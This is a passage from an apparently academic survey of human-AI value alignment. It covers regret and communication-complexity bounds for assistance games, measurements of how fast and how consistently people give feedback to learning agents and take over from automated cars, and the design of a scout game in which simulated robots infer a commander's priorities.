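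The run times in the table measure planning before the meal begins, so they aren't latencies. Once the policy is finished, the robot only has to update its belief after each human action and look up its response, which is quick. Planning time adds to the latency when a correction reveals something the policy didn't cover, such as a recipe that wasn't on the list.

### Learning to help over many rounds

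Malik and colleagues' robot starts with the list of possible objectives and a model of how the person behaves. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a pair who have to develop an understanding through practice. For example, the pair might be a robot that can perform twenty routines and an owner who might make any of a hundred requests, using a remote control with five unlabelled buttons.

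The game lasts $T$ rounds. In each round, the person has one of $N$ preferences and takes one of $M_H$ actions, here pressing a button. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds with one of $M_A$ actions. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Preferences can change from round to round, but their sequence must not depend on the players' actions. The assistant also observes the reward, which makes its task easier than in Chan and colleagues' bandit model, where the robot saw only requests.

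*Assistance regret* measures how far the pair falls short of the best fixed strategies they could have used, judged in hindsight:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The person's strategy $\pi_H$ maps preferences to buttons, and the assistant's strategy $\pi_A$ maps buttons to routines. Regret measures how far the pair falls short of a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best strategies earn, so with $\alpha = 0.63$ the pair has to earn 63% as much as they do. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

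Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players whose regret, with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The person works out a good code, changing it only about $\sqrt{T}$ times, and the assistant learns each code by trial and error. A learner that has to follow $p$ codes in succession has regret of about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$. The person should therefore change codes rarely, and the assistant should learn each new one quickly.

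If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a dictionary that translates sequences of button presses into complete assistant strategies, the person can announce each new code instead of letting the assistant discover it. Regret then grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the average regret per round down to 0.01 takes $10^4$ rounds at this rate, compared with $10^8$ at the slower rate when the assistant has to discover each code. At ten requests a day, that is less than three years compared with about 27,000.

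Both guarantees require the person, as well as the assistant, to follow an algorithm. The person would have to remember every past preference and repeatedly solve an optimisation problem over joint strategies, which ordinary people will not do. The theorems show that two well-designed players can cooperate efficiently, but not how well the assistant's algorithm works with an ordinary person.

### Why 63% is the limit

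Choosing the routines for the five buttons is an example of *maximum coverage*, the problem of picking $k$ sets that together contain as many items as possible. Here each set consists of the requests that one routine satisfies. A simple greedy method gives the first button the routine that satisfies the most requests, the second button the routine that satisfies the most remaining requests, and so on. If some choice of five routines satisfies every request, then at each step some routine satisfies at least a fifth of the remaining requests. After five steps, at most $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the requests remain. With $k$ buttons, the maximum fraction remaining is $(1 - 1/k)^k$, which rises toward $1/e$, or about 37%, as $k$ grows. The greedy method therefore satisfies at least 63% of the requests whenever some choice of $k$ routines could satisfy them all.

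In 1998 the computer scientist Uriel Feige proved that doing better is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Feige showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases in which $k$ sets cover everything from cases in which no $k$ sets cover even slightly more than 63%.

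Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this into a limit on learning. Suppose an efficient algorithm had slowly growing regret for some $\alpha$ above $1 - 1/e$. One could run it on random requests drawn from a coverage problem and tell from its average reward, after a reasonable number of rounds, which of Feige's two cases applied. Because the requests are random, this would put every NP problem in RP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering yes and with at most a one-half chance of wrongly answering no. So no efficient algorithm can beat the factor $1 - 1/e$ unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false but nobody has disproved.

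The limit applies to the worst case and depends on the person having too few signals. If the remote had a hundred buttons, the owner could use a separate one for each request, and the coverage problem would disappear. Under time pressure, people often have only a push or a single word to express many possible wishes, so the hard cases are relevant to a moving robot.

This also explains why the problem remains difficult after Malik and colleagues' improvement. Once the assistant has a strategy, the person's best reply is easy to calculate for any number of preferences. But the assistant still has $M_A^{M_H}$ strategies to choose from. With twenty routines and five buttons, that is 3.2 million strategies, and each extra button multiplies the number by twenty. In the cooking problems, too, the amount of computation rose fastest with the number of actions available to the human.

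None of the guarantees holds if preferences can respond adversarially to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that with three preferences and two signals, any pair of learners can then lose at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the best fixed strategies ($\alpha = 1$), however long they interact. With many signals, the loss approaches half a point. The proof uses an opponent that watches the players and always picks the preference their current code conveys worst. Real people are not this adversarial, but the positive theorems don't cover people like Bob, the user whom a recommender converted to conspiracy theories, because his preferences depended on what the system had shown him.

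### How much two agents have to tell each other

Other researchers ignore computation and study how much information the parties must exchange. This work began in 1976, when the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents can't knowingly disagree if they share a *prior*, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asks how long they have to talk before they agree.

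Suppose the quantity in question is how bad it would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, to carry a full mug over a particular laptop. The owner and the robot know different things about it and take turns announcing their current estimates. Aaronson shows that they will agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, after a number of messages of order

$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

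even if each message is only two bits long. As long as they disagree, each estimate behaves like a random walk with steps of about $\varepsilon$, and a walk confined between 0 and 1 can take only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ such steps before it reaches an end. Surprisingly, the number doesn't depend on how much either party knows.

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, this comes to about a million messages. Aaronson's best lower bound that applies to every method of communication is only of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 6.6 bits. Ignoring constants, these bounds put the communication needed for hard cases of a single question between seven and two million bits.

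*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the problem to $M$ objectives and $N$ agents, any of whom may be a person or a machine. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of up to $D$ possible states of the world. The agents may start from different priors. They exchange messages, rule out states and revise their estimates until, with high probability, every pair agrees on every objective to within $\varepsilon$.

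Nayebi proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can always do this, after a number of messages of order at most

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

The left-hand term arises because the agents start with different priors. For each objective, they first exchange messages until they can construct a shared prior, and then they proceed as in Aaronson's setting. This makes the number of messages depend on $D$, which it didn't when the agents shared a prior from the start. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe a room, $D$ is about a billion, and two agents could need about four billion messages to construct a shared prior for one objective.

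The lower bound is

$$\Omega\left(M N^2 \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

bits, where $\Omega$ means "at least of this order". It holds for every method of communication and for agents of unlimited intelligence. The complete proof in an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, uses agents who share a uniform prior, so different starting beliefs aren't the source of the difficulty. This makes the bound compatible with Aaronson's result. Agreement on one question can be cheap however much the parties know, but a million unrelated questions cost a million times as much as one.

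Agreement in this sense is weaker than alignment in that its definition treats all agents alike. The definition is met even if the owner adopts the robot's opinion about the laptop. If the robot is meant to serve its owner, the estimates must converge on the owner's judgement.

### Seven days of talking

Suppose one person and one machine have to agree on a million distinct objectives with a tolerance of 1%. For this single pair, each objective requires $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, so the total is about 6.6 million bits with constants ignored. At 10 bits a second, a recent estimate of how fast people process information in deliberate tasks, the person would need 7.7 days without a break.

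Nayebi proves a higher lower bound for a restricted class of methods, in which no message changes any agent's beliefs too abruptly and the agents build a shared prior before they settle each objective. The minimum communication per objective then rises by about $D\nu$ bits, where $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors were. With only a thousand states ($D = 1000$) and $\nu = 0.1$, the minimum time rises from 7.7 days to about 123 days.

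The theorem states that, in the worst case, a set of objectives can require this much communication, but people's wishes are seldom a million unrelated facts. If the value of every outcome is a weighted sum of twenty goals that the machine can measure, the person needs to convey only the twenty weights. Specifying each weight to within 0.05 percentage points keeps the combined error below 1%. That requires about 11 bits per weight, or 220 bits in total, which take 22 seconds to convey at the same rate.

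Good priors also reduce communication time, though by less. Suppose the machine's initial guesses are right for 99% of the million objectives and the errors are scattered at random. The person still has to indicate which guesses are wrong and supply the right values. With ideal coding, this takes an average of 0.15 bits per objective, which reduces the 7.7 days to about four hours. The machine also has to get its initial knowledge from somewhere, but learning from text that people wrote for other reasons takes none of the owner's time. The owner then only has to communicate what the text leaves unsettled through their slow channel.

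Nayebi similarly recommends that designers compress the list of objectives, delegate some of them or disclose them progressively. Progressive disclosure is close to alignment during interaction. If an errand raises three of the million questions, settling those takes about 20 bits, or two seconds, and most of the rest will never come up. Progressive disclosure is probably the best answer to the seven-day figure, but those two seconds of communication then have to happen during the errand, when the mug is already on its way to the desk.

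Limits on computing power make the guarantees much weaker. Nayebi gives a bound for agents that imitate perfect reasoners by sampling. For two such agents who share a prior and accept an error of one half on one question, the bound is around $10^{10^{13}}$ elementary operations. This is too large to be a useful guarantee, but it is an upper bound for one protocol, and agreement may take far fewer steps. Aaronson also calls his own sampling procedure impractical.

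A lower bound for the same kind of protocol is more informative. If two agents' priors differ by only $\nu$, in some cases they must draw at least about $1/\nu$ samples before sending any messages. A difference of one part in a million can therefore take about a million samples to find. Nayebi infers that systems that learn from finite samples will always mishandle some rare situations, and that oversight should concentrate on the dangerous ones. An agent can do this sampling before the interaction starts if the designers have some idea of which rare situations to look for.

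### From growth rates to seconds

All of these bounds are *asymptotic*, meaning they describe how a quantity grows and leave out constant factors. For small problems, the missing constants can matter more than the growth rate. If human and assistant have three actions each and the hidden constant is 1, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' $T^{3/4}$ bound is larger than $T$ for more than a billion rounds. Nobody can lose more than one point per round, so the bound guarantees nothing until then. With the shared dictionary, it becomes informative after about five million rounds. The algorithms may do well much sooner, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

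Regret also adds up losses over the whole interaction, whereas a hard deadline applies to each occasion. A total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages only 0.01 per round, but it could still mean that the system ruined 100 laptops.

The time needed to exchange a given number of messages depends on how fast they are exchanged and how long each one is. A million messages take one second if two machines exchange them at a microsecond each, and more than eleven days if a person needs a second for each. Some of Nayebi's messages are real numbers, which could have infinitely many digits, but the same bound holds when agents may only report whether their estimate is high, medium or low.

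To guarantee that a robot will respond in time, an engineer needs the longest possible run time for a fixed problem on particular hardware. Malik and colleagues report run times, but these are averages for small problems. Their sampling planner suggests a more practical way to meet a deadline, because a robot can stop it at any moment and act on the best plan found so far. A shortage of time then lowers the quality of the plan instead of delaying the response. A faster processor can draw more samples in the last half-second before the mug reaches the laptop, but it won't increase how much the owner can convey in that time, which is five bits at 10 bits a second.

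## Measurements of how fast and how precisely people give feedback

By the time a person has watched a robot move a mug, judged its path and pressed a key to object, the robot may have made several more movements. If it attributes the objection to its current action, it learns to avoid the wrong one. Researchers call the problem of working out which past action a piece of feedback refers to *credit assignment*. Solving it depends on knowing how long people usually take to respond.

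### Matching late feedback to the right action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a learner called TAMER. A trainer watches the program act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The program learns to predict how the trainer would rate each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assume the trainer has already considered the consequences.

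In Tetris the program made less than one move a second, so trainers could rate each move before the next. Their other test was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate single actions. Knox and Stone therefore treated the trainer's delay as random, with a probability density $f$ that is zero below 0.2 seconds, since people can't react faster than that. If an action began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its credit is

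$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the trainer meant that action.

For Mountain Car, every feedback delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was assumed to be equally likely. If the car pushes left twice and then right twice, and the trainer presses the "bad" key just as the last action ends, the key press would be treated as a response to what the car did 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

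| Action | Seconds before the key press | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right (latest) | 0 to 0.15 | 0 |
| Right | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Left | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Left | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 |

In a simplified version, the program stores one predicted rating per direction, both starting at zero. (The real program also uses position and speed.) Its prediction for the whole window is zero and the trainer's rating is −1, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rating for left falls by 0.075 and the rating for right by 0.025. A program that assigned the whole error to its latest action would have lowered only the rating for right, which may be the direction the trainer wanted.

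The window works badly for trainers who react more slowly than it allows. If a trainer takes a full second to react, the car applies the feedback only to later actions, not to the one the trainer disliked.

Nineteen people trained programs to solve Mountain Car, and the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest. Nine others trained programs to play Tetris, which cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. Methods that search over whole strategies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games.

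Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to a neural network that learns from screen images. TAMER adjusts its predictions so that their weighted sum matches the trainer's rating. Deep TAMER compares the rating $h$ with the prediction $\hat{H}$ for each action separately, and minimises

$$w\,[\hat{H}(s,a) - h]^2$$

where $w$ is the action's credit. The window runs from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the feedback. At 20 frames a second it covers 76 frames, each with a credit of about 1.3%, so one rating says very little about which frame mattered. The program has to separate them over many ratings, and it stores old feedback so that it can learn from it repeatedly.

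The window had to be this long because trainers in the game, Atari Bowling, tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, which put their feedback 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues also tried a delay distribution from the earlier TAMER work that peaks at about 0.3 seconds. It places only about 1% of the credit on actions more than 2 seconds old, compared with 53% for the long window, and agents trained with it played worse. The right window therefore depends on when the result of an action becomes visible, as well as on human reflexes.

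Nine people each practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then spent 15 minutes training a program to play a video game. On average, the programs outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training, and six of the nine ended up better than their trainers. But part of the network had already learnt to compress the game's images before these sessions, so the 15 minutes don't include all of the programs' learning.

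### Continuous ratings and changing standards

Pressing keys leaves long gaps between ratings. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) instead had trainers hold a mouse pointer over a scale, so the program received a rating at every step. They recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks. Each gave 10 minutes of feedback on Bowling, on a maze with hidden treasure, and on a game of hide-and-seek. During this time, a second network learnt to imitate the person's ratings, and it then provided the ratings for another 10 minutes.

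In the two maze games, programs trained with human feedback reached success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning method without it, and matched that method's performance in half the training time. The gain in Bowling was slight. The programs also learned from the game's own reward for finding the treasure or catching the hider.

GUIDE replaces the window with a fixed delay, applying each rating to what the program was doing two seconds earlier in Bowling or one second earlier in the mazes. Zhang and colleagues chose these figures after trying the games themselves. The ratings came about every half-second, so a trainer half a second slower than the researchers would have rated the wrong step every time. Trainers with quicker reflexes tended to produce better hide-and-seek programs, as one would expect if a single delay doesn't fit everyone.

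Feedback can be inconsistent as well as late. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the ratings from the same 50 people and found that near-identical behaviour often got very different ratings at different times in a session. They attribute this to trainers rewarding any sensible exploration at first and expecting results later. Knox and Stone suspected this in 2009 but didn't test it. Ji and Chen's evidence is mostly plots and selected examples, which don't separate a change in standards from inattention or noise.

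Ji and Chen address this problem by comparing each rating only with others given within the same five seconds. Ten ratings yield 45 comparisons, and a difference smaller than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. The method beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 trainers who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, but with all 50 trainers it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. A second version, in which models of all 50 trainers vote on each comparison, did best in all three games and also beat rewards that experts had written for the two mazes.

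Voting helps when everyone wants the same thing, and here the trainers all wanted the program to win. Where preferences differ, as they do among coffee drinkers, voting would average out the differences. The improvement also came after the trainers had left, so it shows how to get more out of recorded feedback rather than how to respond to feedback sooner.

### Response times under a deadline

Lateness has no consequences for a trainer in a bowling game, but driving experiments measure how fast people respond when it does, at least in simulation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which a car drove itself until it signalled for help or met a hazard. The takeover time ran from that moment until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 average takeover times, from 4,556 participants,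 was 2.72 seconds.

The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, mostly because the experiments differed. Drivers took nearly 20 seconds in a study that gave them a 60-second countdown, but in another they braked for a bright red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. Within studies, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they were given more time. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how long people think they have, and 2.72 seconds isn't a biological limit. Drivers also took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, although few studies made that comparison. People would probably stop a robot arm sooner if it beeped before crossing the laptop than if it flashed a light.

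A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, also associates longer time allowances with slower takeovers. However, it links urgent requests to takeover times 37% longer, whereas de Winter and his co-authors found that urgent situations made drivers faster. The results may differ because an alarming signal and a nearby obstacle are different kinds of urgency.

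The first response is also only the start of a correction. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* recorded 540 takeovers in which drivers pressed a button after 3.12 seconds on average. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the car, and 21 seconds in the slowest case. But in road-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane, which is less than the fastest average in the 129 studies.

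People respond much faster when they can predict what is coming. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) found in *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* that speakers of ten languages answered yes-or-no questions after a gap of about 0.2 seconds on average. Preparing even one word takes longer than that, so listeners must start on their answer before the question ends. This suggests that a robot will get corrections earlier if its next move is obvious, but the 0.2-second gap is a poor guide to how quickly someone will object to a movement that surprises them.

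### How much information a response carries

The figure of 10 bits a second, which gave 7.7 days for a million objectives, comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They count only differences in behaviour that matter to the task. An advanced typist produces two words a second at about five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

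$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

They applied similar reasoning to a wide range of activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Choosing between responses in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (record) | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
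| Memorising a deck of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

These rates vary tenfold. Zheng and Meister compare them with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses take in, a gap so large that the variation hardly affects their comparison. But it matters a good deal to someone designing a robot, because at 39 bits a second the 7.7 days would shrink to two.

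Most of the other objections that Zheng and Meister discuss concern what people take in. For example, people seem to absorb far more than 10 bits from a glance at a room. Zheng and Meister reply that the sense of detail is partly an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. The limit on people's output matters more for alignment, because a machine can't use an impression that a person never expresses.

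*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that, under this definition of information, hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count because it leaves the text unchanged. But how hard a person pushes, or whether they hesitate, might be informative to a robot. A machine that can interpret such signals could learn more from the same second of behaviour.

In practice, feedback has often carried much less than 10 bits a second. Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 0.8 ratings a second. If each rating meant only good or bad, they conveyed at most 0.8 bits a second, and at that rate the million objectives would take 96 days. GUIDE's trainers gave two ratings a second on a scale. If people can distinguish 20 levels on that scale, the ratings carried at most about 8.6 bits a second. The actual rate must be lower, because consecutive ratings tend to be similar and, as Ji and Chen found, the same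 behaviour doesn't always get the same rating.

The 10-bit figure is also too high for ordinary users, because several of the entries come from record holders. By the same calculation, someone typing 40 words a minute produces 3.3 bits a second.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

Robots can learn an objective from the direction of a person's push, and when the person chooses to step in may also be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* with 120 people from a university community. Each spent an hour supervising a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a block into a hole of matching shape and colour. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong colour, and people could grab it and move it at any time. The study yielded 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

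The experimenters told participants that the robot was learning from them in real time and that their bonus depended on its success. In fact it followed preset paths, and everyone received the full bonus and an explanation afterwards. The deception kept the robot's behaviour independent of the corrections, which makes episodes easier to compare. It also meant that participants could not adapt their timing to a robot that was really improving, as an owner might over weeks.

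Corrections tended to come late. Wang and colleagues grouped them by how much of the planned motion the robot had completed, and their earliest group covered the first 70%. They report that earlier corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, though it isn't entirely clear whether "earlier" means before the 70% mark or before some point within that group. Many people waited until the end. In a ten-second movement, a correction at the 90% mark leaves the robot one second to respond. Waiting did little harm in this task because a block can still be moved just before it drops. People might step in sooner to protect a laptop.

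Wang and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would intervene. It used seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly the robot was heading for the goal and how consistent its direction was. This network predicted interventions better than one given only the inefficiency of the robot's path, which is the feature the Boltzmann-rational model implies. People evidently respond to more than lost efficiency. The researchers split the data by trajectory, so one person's corrections could appear in both the training and the test data. The result may be weaker for people who are not in the training data.

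They then used timing to infer which location the person had in mind. For each candidate goal $g$, they combined the probability of intervening at time $t_c$ with the probability of the spatial evidence $c$, meaning where the person grabbed the arm and how they first moved it:

$$P(g \mid t_c, c) \propto P(t_c \mid g)^{0.8}\, P(c \mid g)^{0.2}$$

For example, suppose the first movement makes the red hole 60% likely and the blue hole 40%. Suppose also that a person who wanted blue would be three times as likely to step in at this moment, because the arm has just turned away from blue. The formula then makes blue 69% likely.

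For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion, combining timing and position gave better estimates than using either alone. When the researchers included the latest corrections, the combination did worse than position alone. By then the person was usually grabbing the arm close to the goal, so position was enough for a good estimate.

Timing added nothing to knowing where the person let go of the arm, because people generally released it very near the hole. Timing is useful earlier because it gives the robot a better guess before the person finishes the correction, when a few tenths of a second may matter. Wang and colleagues tested this only on recorded data, so they haven't yet shown that a robot can use the guess to respond sooner.

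### Tired, distracted and untrained people

Driving researchers have measured the effect of distraction most directly. In the 129-study meta-analysis, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay may be the time it takes to put something down, which would apply equally to an owner carrying shopping.

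Tiredness is harder to study. Drivers who had their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer, but that estimate comes from at most five studies, and closing their eyes doesn't make alert volunteers sleepy. The meta-analysis left out drowsiness because so few studies recorded it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes drowsiness from the fatigue of monotonous watching, which can set in without any urge to sleep. An hour-long experiment with a robot arm that makes frequent mistakes can't reproduce the boredom of supervising one that fails once a month.

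People also get less practice at correcting a system that rarely makes mistakes. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, so averages that include practised drivers underestimate how long a new user takes to respond. If months pass between corrections, an experienced owner may respond more like a beginner. In GUIDE, untrained people taught a program something useful in ten minutes, but they had agreed to do nothing else during that time.

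Average takeover times also understate how long the slowest drivers need, because the distribution has a long tail of late responses. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was 1.123 times the median. If times follow a common skewed distribution, the lognormal, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, one driver in twenty needs more than 5.3 seconds. Conditions that slow people down on average also tend to increase the differences between them.

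Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and Liang and colleagues report that times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators. The comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute times. A beep will probably work better than a light in a kitchen too, but the owner may need more or less than 2.72 seconds to respond. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, but they warn that drivers may take a request that comes too early for a false alarm.

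A robot also needs a rule for when a person doesn't respond. TAMER learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. If a household robot treated silence as approval, it would become most confident about what its owners wanted when they were paying the least attention, such as when they were asleep or looking at their phones.

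## User studies in which people and simulated agents align during a task

When an owner is watching a robot and knows that it is learning, the robot can consider why the owner gave one answer and not another. It can then learn more from the owner's silence than it could if the owner might be asleep. Yuan and colleagues built this reasoning into simulated robots and tested them with students, measuring how well the robots worked out a person's priorities and how well the person could tell what the robots had concluded.

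### The Scout Exploration Game

In Yuan and colleagues' game, the player commands three robot scouts that have to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts can see what a tile holds only when they are near it. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting gold. The goals conflict, since a detour for gold takes time.

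Only the commander knows how much each goal matters. The program assigns the commander one of seven value functions and displays it on the screen. Four of them have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one counts everything except gold. The commander can't steer the scouts or tell them the weights. In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the scout uses its updated weights to pick another route without asking again. If the scouts could keep proposing routes until the commander accepted one, the commander would in effect be steering them.

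Because the researchers assigned the weights, they could check the scouts' estimates against a known answer. But this also means the scouts were not learning the players' own wishes, and no player had to work out what they wanted or changed their mind about it.

Yuan and colleagues' scouts propose whichever routes seem best under the current weights. If all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about bombs can see that the weights are wrong. A learner designed only to gather information would instead propose the routes whose acceptance it could least predict. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because a scout that keeps proposing doubtful routes looks unreliable.

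### From one answer to new weights

The scouts interpret each answer at two levels. At *level 1* they assume that the commander judges every proposal on its merits. Let $w$ be the scouts' current estimate of the four weights, and let $d$ be the difference that a proposal would make to the four goals. The Boltzmann-rational model then gives the probability of acceptance as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\, w \cdot d}}$$

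where $w \cdot d$ is the weighted sum of the differences. The scouts move their estimate in whichever direction would have made the actual answer more likely:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\beta(1-p)\,d \quad \text{(accepted)} \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\beta p\,d \quad \text{(rejected)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If necessary, the scouts then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they still add up to 1.

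Suppose the goals are time, gold, exploration and devices, in that order, and each starts with a weight of 0.25. A scout proposes a shortcut that gains one unit of time and loses one unit of gold, so $d = (1, -1, 0, 0)$. Because the weights are equal, the gain and loss cancel out, and $p$ is 0.5. If $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, accepting the proposal adds 0.1 to the weight of time and subtracts 0.1 from the weight of gold, giving (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25). Rejecting it would have given (0.15, 0.35, 0.25, 0.25).

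If the scout now proposes a similar shortcut, it assigns acceptance a probability of 0.55. A second acceptance would be less surprising than the first, so it would move the two weights by only 0.09. A rejection would move them by 0.11, to (0.24, 0.26, 0.25, 0.25), more than reversing the change from the first answer. The weights of exploration and devices stay at 0.25 throughout, because the scouts can learn only about goals that their proposals trade against each other, and neither shortcut affects these two.

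### What the commander chose not to say

People also convey information by what they leave out. In Yuan and colleagues' example, someone who says they like "warm" coffee probably doesn't want it hot, or they would have said so. At *level 2*, the scouts apply the same reasoning to the commander's answers.

The idea comes from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), which used it to solve the assistance game. The person acts *pedagogically*, choosing actions partly to teach the robot. The robot interprets those actions *pragmatically*, assuming the person chose them partly to teach it. In equilibrium, the person's choices make sense given how the robot will interpret them, and that interpretation is correct given how the person chooses.

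As in Malik and colleagues' cooking problems, doing nothing for a turn can be informative. In Fisac and colleagues' example, the person wants soup but the robot believes that the goal is salad, so the person waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers from the wait that the goal is soup, whereas a robot that interprets actions literally never learns this.

With four possible recipes and a fairly rational simulated person ($\beta = 5$), pragmatic-pedagogic pairs cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a much more erratic person ($\beta = 1$), the figures were 29% and 24%, because mostly random choices reveal little about the intended recipe. The simulated people behaved as the model assumes, so these results show how much pedagogical behaviour would help, but not how often real people behave that way.

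The two sides can also settle on different conventions. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or, if both sides understand it that way, "fetch the red one", and nothing in the mathematics favours the obvious reading. The model also assumes that the person knows what the robot currently believes. Li, Shi and colleagues drop that assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where a simulated person estimates the robot's belief from its past actions. Their method still fails if the person's choices are too random to distinguish one preference from another.

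Finding the full equilibrium means solving a planning problem that is intractable in general, so Yuan and colleagues stop after one round of "I think that you think". Their scouts suppose that the commander knows how level-1 scouts would update, and tends to give whichever answer brings the estimate closest to the true weights $w^*$:

$$q(m) \propto e^{-\beta_2 \lVert w + \eta g(m) - w^* \rVert^2}$$

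Here $m$ is one possible combination of acceptances and rejections, $g(m)$ is the direction in which it would move a level-1 scout's weights, and $\beta_2$ sets how reliably the commander picks the most instructive answer. The scouts then add a further step to the level-1 update,

$$2\beta_2\eta^2\,\bigl(g(m) - \bar{g}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of $g$ over all the answers that the commander could have given, weighted by $q$. The scouts don't know $w^*$, so they use the result of the level-1 update in its place.

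In the shortcut example, acceptance changed the weights to (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25), and the alternative was (0.15, 0.35, 0.25, 0.25). With $\beta_2 = 1$, the extra step moves time and gold by another 0.038 each, and the weights end at about (0.39, 0.11, 0.25, 0.25). When there is only one proposal, the extra step always moves the weights in the same direction as the first, so it speeds up learning from a careful commander but also magnifies the effect of a careless click.

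Both steps are *closed-form*, meaning that the scouts evaluate a formula instead of searching for an answer or retraining a network. Three proposals allow only eight combinations of answers, so an update takes a small amount of arithmetic on lists of four numbers. The scouts also keep only a point estimate of the weights, which is enough for choosing a route because a route's value is a weighted sum and depends only on the average weights. But a point estimate doesn't record confidence, so the scouts can't distinguish a well-supported weight of 0.25 from one they have never tested.

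Planning the routes is harder than updating the weights. Yuan and colleagues put the number of possible joint plans at $400^3$, or 64 million, so the scouts use rules of thumb to shortlist plans.

### What the players and scouts learnt

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a brief reason for each, such as the route being among the top 1% for saving time. The third saw the brief reason and a full explanation, which set out drawbacks as well as benefits and showed how the scouts' estimated weights were changing.

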